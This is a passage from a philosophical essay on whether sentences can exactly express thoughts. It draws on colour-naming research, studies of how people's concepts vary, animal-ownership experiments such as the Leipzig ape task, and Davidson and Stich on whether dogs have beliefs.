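With color, the mind does seem to be more precise than the available words. Sperber and Wilson cite an estimate that people can distinguish up to millions of colors, whereas English has a few hundred color terms, of which people often use only about a dozen. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans asked whether anyone could really have as many color concepts as shades they can tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with two very similar shades, red27 and red29. Most people can see that chips in these shades differ, but they have no separate concept for either and would judge both to be red. Evans's followers conclude that experience has nonconceptual content, meaning that it can represent things the person has no concepts for.

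John McDowell replied that people do have the concepts, because anyone looking at a chip can think of its color as "that shade". This concept is as precise as the experience, since it refers to whatever shade the person is seeing. The person can also use it in a sentence, "The chip is that shade", much as Mary could say, "Red looks like this."

A common objection to McDowell is about memory. A concept is supposed to be something a person can use again, so if "that shade" expresses a concept of red27, she should be able to recognize red27 when she next sees it. But people remember colors less precisely than they see them. Someone who can easily tell the two chips apart side by side may not know, moments after one is taken away, whether the next chip she sees is the same shade. Sean Kelly argues that if she can't re-identify the shade, she has no concept of it. Bill Brewer suggests revising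 this requirement, and Philippe Chuard argues that no version of it is necessary.

Another objection is that a person has to see the shade before she can point to it in thought, so the pointing can't be what gives the experience its content. Brewer answers that having the experience is having a content that includes the concept "that shade", so neither the experience nor the thought comes first. Even if Brewer is right, this only defends McDowell against Evans. People might have a concept for every shade they see, but that would not prove that they need those concepts to see the shades.

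An experience can be right or wrong about a color, so it counts as a thought in the broad sense. Whether a sentence can express it depends on what makes it nonconceptual. According to the content view, experiences have a fundamentally different kind of content from beliefs. If sentences can have only the kind that beliefs have, no sentence could express an experience exactly, even with new words, and so even (b) would fail. According to the state view, experiences and beliefs may have the same kind of content and differ only in that a person can have an experience without the relevant concepts. A paint manufacturer with a name for red27 might then be able to express exactly what Ana sees but can't name. José Luis Bermúdez objects that the state view doesn't explain why beliefs require concepts and experiences don't, and that the natural explanation is a difference in their contents. Perception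 is therefore the most serious challenge to (b) so far, but the challenge depends on a disputed theory of content and not just on the number of shades.

The memory objection also implies, more plausibly, that a sentence can come close to a thought because the thought has already lost detail. If Ana sees a scarf in a shop window and describes it to her friend on the train, she has already forgotten some of the detail. "Dark red" may then be close to what she now thinks, even if it falls well short of what she saw.

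### Color words as compression

A language with a word for every shade would be very precise, but nobody could learn it. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) treat color words as lossy compression, which can also shrink a photograph's file by discarding detail that viewers will hardly miss. They used the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialized societies named 330 color chips, and similar data for English.

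In their model, a speaker sees a color chip and says one word, and a listener tries to reconstruct what the speaker has in mind from that word. Because nobody perceives color with perfect precision, the model represents what the speaker has in mind as a spread of probabilities over colors, highest for the chip's own color and lower for colors further away. A vocabulary's complexity is how much information, in bits, its words carry about what the speaker has in mind. Its accuracy is how much information they carry about the color itself, which is highest when the listener's reconstruction is closest to what the speaker had in mind.

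A simplified example with four equally common colors shows how these are related. If one word covers all four, the complexity is 0 bits and the listener can only guess. With two words for two colors each, the complexity is 1 bit and the listener can rule out half the colors. Four words take 2 bits and leave no doubt. An efficient vocabulary gets as much accuracy as possible for its complexity, which means that it minimizes

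complexity − β × accuracy,

where β is the importance of accuracy relative to complexity. If β is 1 or less, a single word for everything is good enough. As β rises, the best vocabulary divides the colors into more and more categories, until each chip has a word of its own.

Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best possible vocabulary for each value of β and found that every language came close to one of them. The best-fitting β averaged about 1.03, which corresponds to giving accuracy only slightly more weight than simplicity. To test whether any way of dividing up the colors would do as well, the researchers made 39 artificial variants of each language by rotating its categories through the hues. For 93% of the languages, the real system was more efficient than all of its variants, and for the rest it was more efficient than most. The main mismatch was that the model predicts a yellow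 category should appear very early, whereas the languages with the simplest systems mainly distinguish black, white and red.

Later work has supported the main result. Gyevnar and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, repeated the analysis and found that languages cluster towards the simpler end of the range. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to names for animals and for containers such as bottles and jars. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of artificial networks to play a color-discrimination game. The networks developed similarly efficient systems, but this depended on their having to use separate symbols, like words, instead of continuous signals. So the trade-off doesn't seem to require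 anything special about human biology.

These studies assume that a speaker's thoughts are more detailed than her words, and explain why it might make sense for a language to leave out the extra detail. They don't independently measure anyone's thoughts. They also cover only single words. A speaker who finds "red" too broad can say "a bit darker than a ripe tomato", which takes only a few seconds, whereas everybody would have to learn a special word.

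### Do two people mean the same by "finch"?

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues averaged the answers of individual speakers, who didn't always agree. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case among the Hadza, nomadic hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. They had no name for the color of many of the tiles the researchers showed them, and there was little agreement on a term for most tiles.

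The meanings of even common English nouns vary from person to person more than people expect. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants compared ten animals and half ten politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and chose the more similar item from each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine. Participants answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Yet two people picked at random were as likely to disagree on a question as to agree.

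Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers. The model adds a group only if doing so explains the answers substantially better. With about 100 people per word, it produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The researchers then applied a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun's meaning exist in the population.

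In conversation, how likely two people are to share a variant matters more than how many variants exist, because nearly everyone could have the same one. If half the population had one variant, 30% had another and 20% had a third, two people would have a 38% chance of sharing one (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). The actual estimates ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. For most questions they guessed about two-thirds, even when almost nobody agreed with them.

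In a second experiment, 1,000 other people judged whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

It is less clear that these are differences in meaning. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have the same concept of a seal but different beliefs or tastes, or may understand "graceful" differently, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who groups penguins with whales because both swim can know as well as anyone which animals are penguins. So the ten to thirty variants are best understood as ways of thinking about finches and seals. How many of these amount to different contents depends on how finely one distinguishes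 contents. On the other hand, a study with more questions or participants from more varied backgrounds might well find more variants.

People might also disagree just because some cases are unclear to everyone. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this from real differences in concepts. They had 253 people adjust the features of cartoon faces to make them look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, and another 684 people rate the emotions in 1,028 of the faces. The raters disagreed most about whether the emotion was positive or negative for the ambiguous faces, with an average distance of 0.88 between two people's ratings, compared with 0.72 for the happy faces and 0.71 for the sad ones. But they disagreed more about how happy a face was for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones, so unclear cases don't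 explain all of the disagreement.

Differences between people's concepts are mainly a problem for listeners. If Ana has her own concept of a finch, "There's a finch on the roof" may express her thought exactly in her version of English, which Enos would call her I-language. Her friend, who has a slightly different concept, may take the sentence to mean something slightly different.

### Understanding without an exact match

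Sperber and Wilson explain how people can understand one another even if neither their words nor their concepts match exactly. The speaker gives evidence of what she has in mind, and the listener draws a conclusion from it rather than simply decoding a thought from a sentence. When Peter asks Mary whether she wants to go to the cinema, she half closes her eyes and pretends to yawn. He infers that she is tired and doesn't want to go, although a yawn encodes neither. Listeners use sentences in the same way, though sentences are much richer evidence than yawns.

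The philosopher Ray Buchanan goes further and argues that there may be no single proposition for the listener to recover. In an example that Hodgson discusses, Tim asks Chet whether everything is ready for their party, and Chet says, "Every beer is in the bucket." "Every beer" could mean every beer they bought for the party or every beer in the house, and "the bucket" could be the one in the kitchen or the one with the ice in it. Nothing in Chet's words or the situation makes one combination the right one. Yet Tim understands him, which Buchanan takes to refute the standard view that a listener has to grasp the one proposition the speaker meant. Hodgson's milder response is that Chet means many closely related propositions and says all of them at once.

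On either account, Tim learns where the beer is and that he doesn't have to do anything about it, which is what he needs to know. The differences between the candidate propositions would matter only if, say, a forgotten beer turned up at the back of the fridge. Then Tim might complain that Chet had said *every* beer, and Chet could answer that he meant the ones for the guests. Because people overestimate how far others agree with them, many mismatches probably go unnoticed until something like this happens. A second sentence is then usually enough to clear up the misunderstanding, even if it isn't exact either.

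## Does a dog guarding a bone think that the bone is its own?

Ana can correct a friend who gets her thought slightly wrong. When a dog lies over a bone and growls at another dog, people may say, "He thinks it's his," and the dog can't correct them. To find out whether they are right, we have to work out what that sentence implies and compare it with what dogs and other animals do.

### What "mine" implies

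The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on ownership lists three rights that owners often have: to use a thing, to decide whether others may use it, and to sell it or give it away. Suppose Ana owns a bicycle. She may ride it and may refuse to lend it. She may also sell it to her friend, who then has the same rights over it. The bicycle is still hers when she leaves it at the station and takes the train. If somebody steals it, other people will normally take her side, and some may help her get it back.

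The thief possesses the bicycle but doesn't own it. *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* (Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues, 2020) defines possession as physical control of an object or closeness to it. It defines ownership as norms that people recognize and respect about who may do what with an object, whoever has it at the moment. The thief can possess the bicycle without any of the things that make it Ana's. He has no right to keep others off it, and no bystander has to take his side. If he leaves it outside a shop and someone else rides away on it, he no longer possesses it. He can hand the bicycle to a friend, but he can't give the friend a claim to it.

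Even for people, it isn't settled what "mine" implies. According to the encyclopedia, some theorists think the core of ownership is the right to exclude others, some think it is the exclusive authority to decide how a thing is used, and others treat it as a bundle of rights, none of which is essential. People can also feel that something is theirs when nobody else agrees. Someone who always sits at the same library table may come to think of it as her spot, but if she told a stranger to move, the other readers probably wouldn't support her. A dog could likewise have a feeling of ownership that no other dog recognized. But the person at the library at least thinks that the stranger *ought* to move, and it isn't obvious that a dog thinks anything like that.

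### Five sentences for one growl

The dog might be thinking one of several simpler things. The table lists five candidates, starting with the most demanding, and the behavior that would help us choose between them.

| Candidate | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "This bone is mine." | The dog leaves other dogs' bones alone, even when they are away and can't defend them. | It takes any bone that no other dog can defend. |
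| "This bone is for me, even when I leave it." | It comes back for the bone and challenges a dog that has taken it in the meantime. | It loses interest once it has let go of the bone. |
| "I have this bone, and others will let me keep it." | While it holds the bone, it stays relaxed near dogs that could easily take it. | It runs off with the bone whenever a stronger dog comes near. |
| "I have this bone and will fight for it." | It defends a bone between its paws harder than the same bone a short distance away. | It defends both equally hard. |
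| "Food here: keep others off." | It drives other dogs away from any food nearby, including food it has never touched. | It lets other dogs eat nearby as long as they leave its bone alone. |

The growl fits all five thoughts. A dog might also have more than one of them, since it could be ready to fight for a bone and expect to find it again tomorrow. Only "This bone is mine" involves a right, so it also has consequences for other dogs' bones. Anyone who understands "mine" should also understand "yours", so experiments on ownership often look at how an animal treats what another animal has, and not just how it defends what it has itself.

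### Butterflies that win by being there first

An animal can keep rivals away from something without any idea of a right to it. In the 1970s the zoologist Nick Davies studied speckled wood butterflies in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), from Reflections on Papers Past, describes how he noticed males defending patches of sunlight and chasing other males out. The patches attract females, and their warmth helps the males stay active. When an intruder arrives, the two males fly upwards in a spiral until one gives up. Davies removed residents and let other males settle in their patches before the original residents returned. The new residents always won, according to *Do ownership conventions really exist?*, a University of Maryland lecture slide, and Davies's 1978 paper is subtitled "the resident always wins".

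Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation. Suppose a male gains 2 points if he gets a patch and loses 10 if he is beaten in a fight, and each side has an even chance of winning. Suppose also that every male follows the rule "stay if you are the resident, leave if you are the intruder", and that each is the resident half the time. A male then gets 2 points as a resident and 0 as an intruder, an average of 1. A male who broke the rule by always fighting would still get 2 as a resident, but as an intruder he would meet a resident who fought back, and would average (2 − 10)/2 = −4. His overall average would be (2 − 4)/2 = −1, which is worse than the 1 he would get by following the rule. The opposite rule, by which the intruder stays and the resident leaves, would work just as well in these sums, so theorists compare the rule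 to tossing a coin.

To follow this rule, a butterfly would only need to register who was there first. It would not need to think that it has a right to the patch, even though butterflies that followed the rule would seem to respect one another's property.

Later work suggests that the butterflies may not follow the rule. The Maryland slide reports that in Sweden, returning residents fought long battles and usually won. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, conclude that the butterflies don't use residency as an arbitrary way to settle contests, and a textbook page from Oxford University Press says that biologists have rejected the claim that the resident always wins. Residents may instead win because they tend to be stronger or more aggressive, which could also be how they became residents.

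Like the Swedish males, great tits fight for territory that they no longer occupy. *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)* describes an experiment in which Krebs removed pairs of these birds from their territories, waited until new pairs had moved in, and then released the original pairs. The contests that followed were longer than ordinary contests between residents and intruders, and more of them turned into physical fights. The longer the new pair had held the territory, the more likely it was to win. The original pairs evidently still wanted the territory after losing it, which fits "This is for me, even when I leave it." But if the birds recognized ownership, the new pairs would have deferred to the original pairs' claim, and they didn't.

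Animals that store food also keep an interest in things they have left. Brosnan (2011), in *Property in non-human primates*, mentions jays and kangaroo rats, which hide food for later and may move it to keep it from competitors. She counts storing food as a form of ownership because the animal keeps control of the food without holding it. But she points out that the food may be safe only because it is hidden. A dog that buries a bone may expect to dig it up later without expecting other dogs to leave it alone, since burying the bone makes more sense if they would take it.

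### Leaving another animal's things alone

Some primates do leave things alone when another animal has them. Hamadryas baboons live in harems, each with one male and his females. Brosnan cites 1974 work by Hans Kummer and colleagues, which found that males don't try to claim or mate with females in other males' harems, although the harems meet every day. A female differs from a bone because she can also choose whom to follow, but in 1985 Sigg and Falett found similar restraint with food. Dominant males left food alone when a lower-ranking male had it, though baboons didn't show this restraint when both were female or when one was male and the other female. A male only needed to be near the food for a rival to leave it, and Brosnan adds that in some cases having held it earlier may have been enough. That would be a step towards ownership, because an owner still owns a thing after letting go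 of it.

In *Cues of ownership in long-tailed macaques* (1991), Kummer and Marina Cords studied what an animal had to do for others to treat food as taken. A dominant macaque usually let a lower-ranking one keep a container of food that it could carry away. If the container was tethered to the floor, the dominant animal usually took it, even from a macaque that was holding it. It also usually took a container with a long string that trailed beyond the holder's immediate surroundings. Staying close to the container without holding it did not protect it either.

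None of this would affect ownership. If Ana's scarf trails along the platform, she still owns the far end. "I have this" fits the macaques better than "This is mine", but not perfectly, because in ordinary English an animal gripping a tethered container does have it. The nearest sentence may be "I can leave with this", which few people would have thought of before seeing the experiment.

Kanngiesser and colleagues doubt that either experiment shows respect for a claim. The animals could reach each other, so a dominant baboon may have left food alone to avoid injury. The macaque with the movable container could have escaped with it. Brosnan lists similar explanations for why chimpanzees can sometimes keep meat when a higher-ranking animal is present. A chimpanzee with meat may be unusually determined to keep it, and the higher-ranking animal may want to stay on good terms with a grooming partner.

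The behavior of third parties is better evidence of a norm. Brosnan reports that ravens that aren't involved in a dispute will attack a bird that steals from another. Kummer and Cords found that macaques were more likely to challenge older holders, which are less likely to attract defenders by screaming. They took this to suggest that other macaques uphold possession. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an animal that joins a fight over food may want the food. But if the interpretation is right, a raven or macaque could reasonably think, "I have this, and others will let me keep it." Even then, the others' support covers only what the animal is holding at the time.

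### Apes, children and a 45-second head start

To tell ownership from possession, researchers need a case where the animal with the claim can neither hold the food nor defend it. Kanngiesser and colleagues set up such a case at Leipzig Zoo, where they tested eight chimpanzees and seven bonobos in 14 pairs. The two apes sat in separate rooms with an apparatus between them. Each ape used a stick to push two food pellets along transparent tubes until they dropped onto trays. One ape's pellets had red wrapping and the other's had blue. Either ape could then pull any tray to its own side. In half the sessions, both could start pulling at once. In the other half, one had to wait 45 seconds, and its partner could take all four pellets without risking a fight.

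The researchers expected that working for two pellets would give each ape a claim to them, as it does for young children. But an ape with a head start took all four pellets in 85% of trials for bonobos and 95% for chimpanzees. When both apes could start at once, they got two pellets each in 70% of trials for bonobos and 39% for chimpanzees. Even then, neither bonobos nor chimpanzees took their own pellets more often than chance would predict. If each ape takes one red pellet and one blue one, they have divided the food equally, but without regard for who worked for which pellet.

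The researchers then gave a similar task to 28 four-year-olds in a German city, who worked in pairs for gummy bears in colored containers. On average, the children retrieved about 94% of their own sweets even when one of them had a head start. A child with a head start took everything in only 4% of trials. Across all the sessions, children took something of their partner's in 32 of 224 trials, and in 18 of these they gave it back. The experimenter never said "yours", but about 60% of the children's relevant remarks while they collected the sweets were about ownership, such as "That one isn't yours", and almost none mentioned fairness.

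This is a striking difference, but it's possible to understand ownership without respecting it. Someone who steals Ana's bicycle knows that it isn't his, and an ape could likewise know whose pellets were whose and take them all anyway. The conditions also differed in ways that may have helped the children. The children shared a room, so one who took too much had to face the other, and they put their sweets into lunch bags labelled with their names.

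Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) gave a similar task to 152 children aged five to seven from four societies. *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies* reports that most children left their partner's things alone while the partner was present. When the partner was absent, some children in every society still did so, but how strongly they respected ownership varied considerably between societies. The children who took their partner's things clearly still had a concept of ownership.

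According to research that Kanngiesser and colleagues review in the ape paper, however, toddlers can work out that something belongs to a person who isn't there. They also claim their own toys and win fights over them, no matter who is holding them. Preschoolers enforce other people's claims as well as their own. For apes, there is no conclusive evidence that a bystander will punish a thief. The Leipzig experiment found no sign of ownership in apes once it removed the things that could make possession look like ownership, but this doesn't prove that apes lack the concept.

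### Swapping and holding on

An owner can also trade one thing for another. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that nobody had ever seen two dogs make a "fair and deliberate exchange" of their bones. Chimpanzees do trade food with people. In one study that Brosnan describes, they always traded food they disliked for food they much preferred, and never the reverse. In earlier studies the experimenter accepted any amount in return, and the chimpanzees learned to hand back a tiny piece or just a dab of saliva.

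Chimpanzees are much less willing to trade with each other. Brosnan and Michael Beran gave pairs of chimpanzees tokens that stood for different foods. Some of a chimpanzee's tokens were worthless to it, but its partner could exchange them for food. At first the experimenter wouldn't hand over any food until each chimpanzee had given the other a token, and under this rule they learned to swap useful ones. Once the experimenter dropped the rule, trading ended within the first session, although both animals then got much less food.

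Brosnan concludes that chimpanzees can understand trade but find it too risky when nobody makes the partner complete the deal. A more modest explanation is that they had learned what to do to get food from the experimenter. Either way, a chimpanzee could think "If I give him this, I will get food" without thinking that it owned the token or that its partner would own it afterwards.

Chimpanzees also resemble people in valuing a thing more once they have it. People usually ask for more money to give up a mug than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Brosnan and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between peanut butter in a plastic tube and a frozen stick of juice. In other sessions they gave each chimpanzee one of the two and offered to swap it for the other. Almost half of the chimpanzees kept whichever food they had been given. If having a food made no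 difference, a chimpanzee that preferred juice would have kept the juice but traded away the peanut butter. All of the chimpanzees would give up either food for a banana, so they weren't afraid of trading itself.

The effect didn't appear with toys, which the chimpanzees preferred to exchange. Brosnan adds in *The Evolution of Property* that it appears with tools for getting food, but only if the food is visible and within immediate reach. A person still owns her tools when she has nothing to use them on. The chimpanzees seem attached to things only while they are useful, which supports "I have this" more than "This is mine." It also counts against "Food here: keep others off", at least for chimpanzees, since that sentence applies equally to food in an animal's hand and the same food a meter away.

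### How much does "mine" require?

Brosnan thinks that other primates have part of what property requires. She treats possession and ownership as two forms of property, and argues that several species have at least possession. She thinks people also have a norm that protects things outside the owner's control and a language in which to enlist help. A chimpanzee can't tell its companions about a theft they didn't see, so they can't do anything about it. Kanngiesser and colleagues seriously doubt that people and other animals share an evolved predisposition for ownership. Their experiment can't settle this disagreement, because an ape that understood ownership but had no reason to think that anyone would enforce it might also take all four pellets.

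Even people's sense of ownership may be simpler than the legal concept. Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, argues that intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two mental systems, neither specific to ownership. One deals with competition for resources, and many species have it. The other deals with mutually beneficial cooperation, such as sharing and trade. Friedman (2023), in *Ownership and willingness to compete for resources*, explains how the competitive system would work. The mind tracks how often someone has been with an object and whether she has defended or changed it, and sums this up as the strength of her connection to it. A strong connection can produce the feeling that she owns the object or that she would fight for it.

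Friedman thinks this works well for in-between cases. If someone leaves her train seat to buy coffee, her friend may tell a stranger that the seat is hers, although neither friend thinks she owns part of the train. But he doubts that the strength of someone's connection to a thing can explain ownership in general. Even young children know that people own things they don't like or want, and presumably wouldn't fight for. If Anna is chasing a butterfly and Beth steps in and catches it, most people say it is Beth's, although Anna may want it just as much. Keeping track of everybody's dealings with every object would also be much more work than assuming that whatever is on Beth's land is hers, including things she has never noticed.

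Kanngiesser (2023), in *The missing link?*, applies Boyer's distinction to other primates. She finds evidence for a psychology of possession, which comes from competition, but not for a psychology of ownership. If dogs are similar, "He thinks it's his" describes the competitive part of the dog's thought roughly correctly but also implies a cooperative part that the thought lacks.

We could try to avoid the misleading parts of "mine" by inventing a term. Boyer considers natural language too ambiguous for describing ownership psychology and uses a code-like notation instead. *Computational theories should be made with natural language instead of meaningless code* (2023), a commentary on his article, objects that arbitrary code is even more ambiguous, which is why the best programmers name things in ordinary words. Boyer returned to the question of a special vocabulary in his response, *Ownership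 psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (2023). For the dog, we could stipulate that "the dog blorks the bone" expresses exactly how the dog thinks of the bone. But "blork" has the same drawback as "Xyzzies", because to explain it we would have to use ordinary English to describe what the dog does.

### Which sentences are left?

Most of this evidence is about primates, birds and butterflies, so it bears on dogs only indirectly. *Jealousy in Dogs* (Harris and Prouvost, 2014) studied dogs themselves, but with attention at stake instead of food. Owners behaved affectionately either towards what seemed to be another dog or towards objects that couldn't be rivals. The dogs were more likely to snap, push at their owner or the rival, or get between the two when there seemed to be a rival. This suggests that guarding can be a response to a particular rival, though it gives no reason to think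 that dogs believe they own their owners. When a dog growls over a bone, the other dog may therefore matter as much as the bone.

Of the five candidates, "This bone is mine" has the least support. It implies that an animal could recognize a claim even when the claimant can't hold the thing, defend it or carry it off. None of the animal experiments clearly shows this, and the apes in Leipzig gave no sign of it. We can't rule out that a dog has the thought, just as we can't rule out that the apes knew they were stealing. But simpler thoughts explain the behavior equally well, so there is no good reason to attribute this one. "Food here: keep others off" implies too little, because it leaves out whether an animal is holding the thing, which matters to macaques and chimpanzees. Anyone with two dogs and two bones could test whether it matters to dogs too.

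The three remaining sentences say different things, and experiments could help us to choose between them. We could take the bone away, give it to another dog and see whether the first dog challenges it. Or we could see whether the dog stays where it is or runs off with the bone when a stronger dog comes near. Suppose the results favored "I have this bone and will fight for it." That sentence has close relatives, including these:

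- "This bone is under my paws, and I will fight for it."
- "I can get to this food before he can, and I will fight for it."
- "If he touches this, I will bite him."

Some of these differences can also be tested. Kummer and Cords tied a container to the floor so that a macaque could hold it but not leave with it, and the macaques behaved differently than when the container could be carried away. A similar experiment might distinguish "I have this bone" from "This bone is under my paws."

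Other differences may have no effect on anything the dog does. In English, a bone is part of a skeleton, so a rubber bone isn't really a bone. If the dog guards both in the same way and never treats them differently elsewhere, we can't tell from its behavior whether "bone" or "chewable thing" is the better word. Similarly, "I will fight for it" can be a prediction or a decision. Ana can distinguish the two, since she might predict that she will lose her temper with the waiter while deciding not to, but a dog may never do anything that depends on the distinction.

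The pupil who had measured the sides of a triangle but never considered its angles believed that it was equilateral, not that it was equiangular. She could have explained why "equiangular" was the wrong word for her belief if someone had taught it to her. But if the dog draws no distinction between a bone and a chewable thing, there may be nothing in its thought that makes one description right and the other wrong. Some philosophers go further and conclude that the dog has no belief about the bone at all.

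## If no sentence fits exactly, does the animal think at all?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing the neighbor's cat, which runs towards an oak tree but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't notice and runs on to the oak, where it rears up and scratches at the trunk. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is up the oak.

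Davidson, who had argued against the idea of an untranslatable language, retold this story in "Rational Animals" (1982) and asked what exactly the dog was supposed to believe. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person who had chased the cat could tell us that she hadn't thought about the tree's age. The dog can't tell us, and its scratching fits both "The cat went up the oak" and "The cat went up the oldest tree in sight". It also fits "The small furry object is in the tallest object in the yard". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives similar examples.

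Someone could turn these doubts into an argument that the dog has no beliefs:

1. If the dog has a belief, the belief has a definite content.
2. The content of a belief depends on the believer's concepts and other beliefs, and a dog's are very different from ours.
3. So no sentence of a human language gives the content of the dog's belief exactly.
4. If no sentence gives the content of a belief exactly, the belief has no definite content.
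5. So the dog has no beliefs.

*Thoughts Animals Can Think* calls a similar line of reasoning the specificity argument. Neither of the two philosophers most often linked with it accepted every step. Davidson held that a creature without language has no thoughts, but he didn't think that each thought needs its own sentence, and he saw no reason to suppose that people can't think what they can't say. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, presents the argument as one half of a dilemma. The other half is that we explain dogs' behavior the same way we explain people's. A man who wants a beer goes to the refrigerator because he saw his wife put some there, and a dog that wants a bone goes where it saw its master bury one.

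### What a dog doesn't know about bones

Stich questions whether his dog Fido believes that there is a meaty bone buried in the yard, though it seems natural to say so. Fido knows very little about bones. He doesn't know where they come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. A plastic bone with the right flavoring would fool him, and nobody could explain the difference to him. We would hesitate to say that a person that ignorant and unable to learn had any beliefs about bones, so Stich asks why we should say it of Fido. The same argument applies to meat, yards and burying.

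In "Thought and Talk", Davidson (1975) gives a general reason to think that ignorance matters. He argues that what a belief is about depends on its place in a network of other beliefs, most of them true. He wonders whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star, and someone who believes none of this may not be thinking about the earth. Similarly, a dog with a belief about a cat would need many general beliefs, such as that cats are animals, that they move around and that they continue to exist as they move. Davidson admits that there is no fixed list of these beliefs. Stich largely agrees, but thinks the other beliefs have to be like ours, whether or not they are true.

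But if every difference in the network of beliefs changed a belief's content, no two people could ever share a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers reject Davidson's view for this reason. Two people can both believe that there is a finch on the roof even if they disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A defender of Davidson could answer that people's networks overlap enough for them to share beliefs, while a dog's doesn't overlap enough with ours. But dogs and people share some of the network too, so the defender would have to say how much overlap is enough. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, cite evidence that many animals, like human infants, treat objects as things that last and that have several properties at once. A dog that waits under a tree after a cat has climbed it behaves as if the cat still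 exists and may come down.

We can therefore reasonably accept that the content of a belief depends partly on what else the believer thinks. Probably no ordinary English sentence fits the dog's belief exactly. But both points also apply to people, to a lesser degree.

### Does the dog need the concept of belief?

Davidson had another argument, which doesn't depend on finding the right sentence. He claimed that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and that having that concept requires language.

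Davidson's argument for the first claim is about surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A noise might merely startle him, but to be surprised about the coin, he has to realize that his belief was false, and that realization is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that anyone with a general stock of beliefs must sometimes be open to surprises like this.

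Davidson supported the second claim with an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could see which direction a tree was in, but she would need to look from two places to work out how far away it was. He thought that people get the idea of an objective world, about which they can be right or wrong, in a similar way, when two of them respond to the same thing and language connects their points of view. He put the word "argument" in quotation marks and admitted that he couldn't show this was the only way to get the idea.

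How convincing this is depends on what having the concept of belief involves. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, distinguishes several versions and argues that the evidence counts against one premise or another. On a demanding version, a believer must be able to pass a false-belief test, such as predicting that a girl will look for her ball where she left it, even though someone has since moved it. Children can usually do this by the age of five. But Starzak and Newen describe a three-year-old who believes that her uncle Bob will visit tomorrow and starts to paint a picture for him. If belief required passing the test, many children her age would have no beliefs about a visit they were talking about.

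A much weaker version requires only that the believer grasp that things may not be as she takes them to be. Language is then less obviously necessary. Suppose Malcolm's dog gives up on the oak, sniffs around and tries the maple. It may not be thinking "My belief was false", but it has responded to its mistake.

If Davidson's argument succeeded, it would show that belief requires language, not that it requires an exact sentence. The dog would have no beliefs, even if "The cat is up the oak" fitted its state of mind perfectly, because it has no language. A person who could talk about most things would still have beliefs that she couldn't put into words.

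### Which cat and which tree?

David Armstrong, whose 1973 book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* Stich discusses, thought that we can report what a dog's belief is about without claiming to know how the dog thinks of it. Philosophers call such a report *de re*, and one that also tries to capture the believer's own way of thinking *de dicto*. In a *de re* example that Starzak and Newen borrow, a boy called Davy comes home in tears from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Davy doesn't know his teacher's name, but the report is true and explains why he is crying.

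Armstrong's own example is "The dog believes that his master is at the door." He takes this to mean that the dog has one concept that picks out the man we call its master, another that picks out the door, and a third that picks out roughly the same relation as our word "at". The sentence doesn't specify what these concepts are like. If we interpret sentences about Malcolm's dog in the same way, we can say either "the oak" or "the oldest tree in sight", because both pick out the tree the dog is scratching.

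Stich objects that English belief reports don't work like this. We may be able to swap one name for another in them, but we can't swap descriptions of what the thing is like or what it does. Suppose Jones believes the department chairman is going to audit his class. Suppose also that, by coincidence, the people who are going to audit it are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Stich concedes that Armstrong could avoid this problem by inventing a new verb, "believes*", that does allow such swaps.

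Stich's more serious objection is to Armstrong's hope that animal psychologists might eventually discover the exact content of a dog's belief, even if it took generations. Stich imagines that they succeed in listing every shape, smell and texture that makes Fido treat something as a bone. "Fido believes that there is a bone in front of him" would still imply too much. It would be even worse to say that Fido believes there is an object in front of him with certain organic molecules on its surface, since Fido knows no chemistry.

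This shows that we can know what a dog responds to without having a sentence for what it thinks, though it doesn't rule out such a sentence. The encyclopedia mentions philosophers, including José Luis Bermúdez, who would define the words in a report so that the report attributes to the animal only what its behavior supports. Such reports could be exact, but their words, like "blork", would need explaining in ordinary English.

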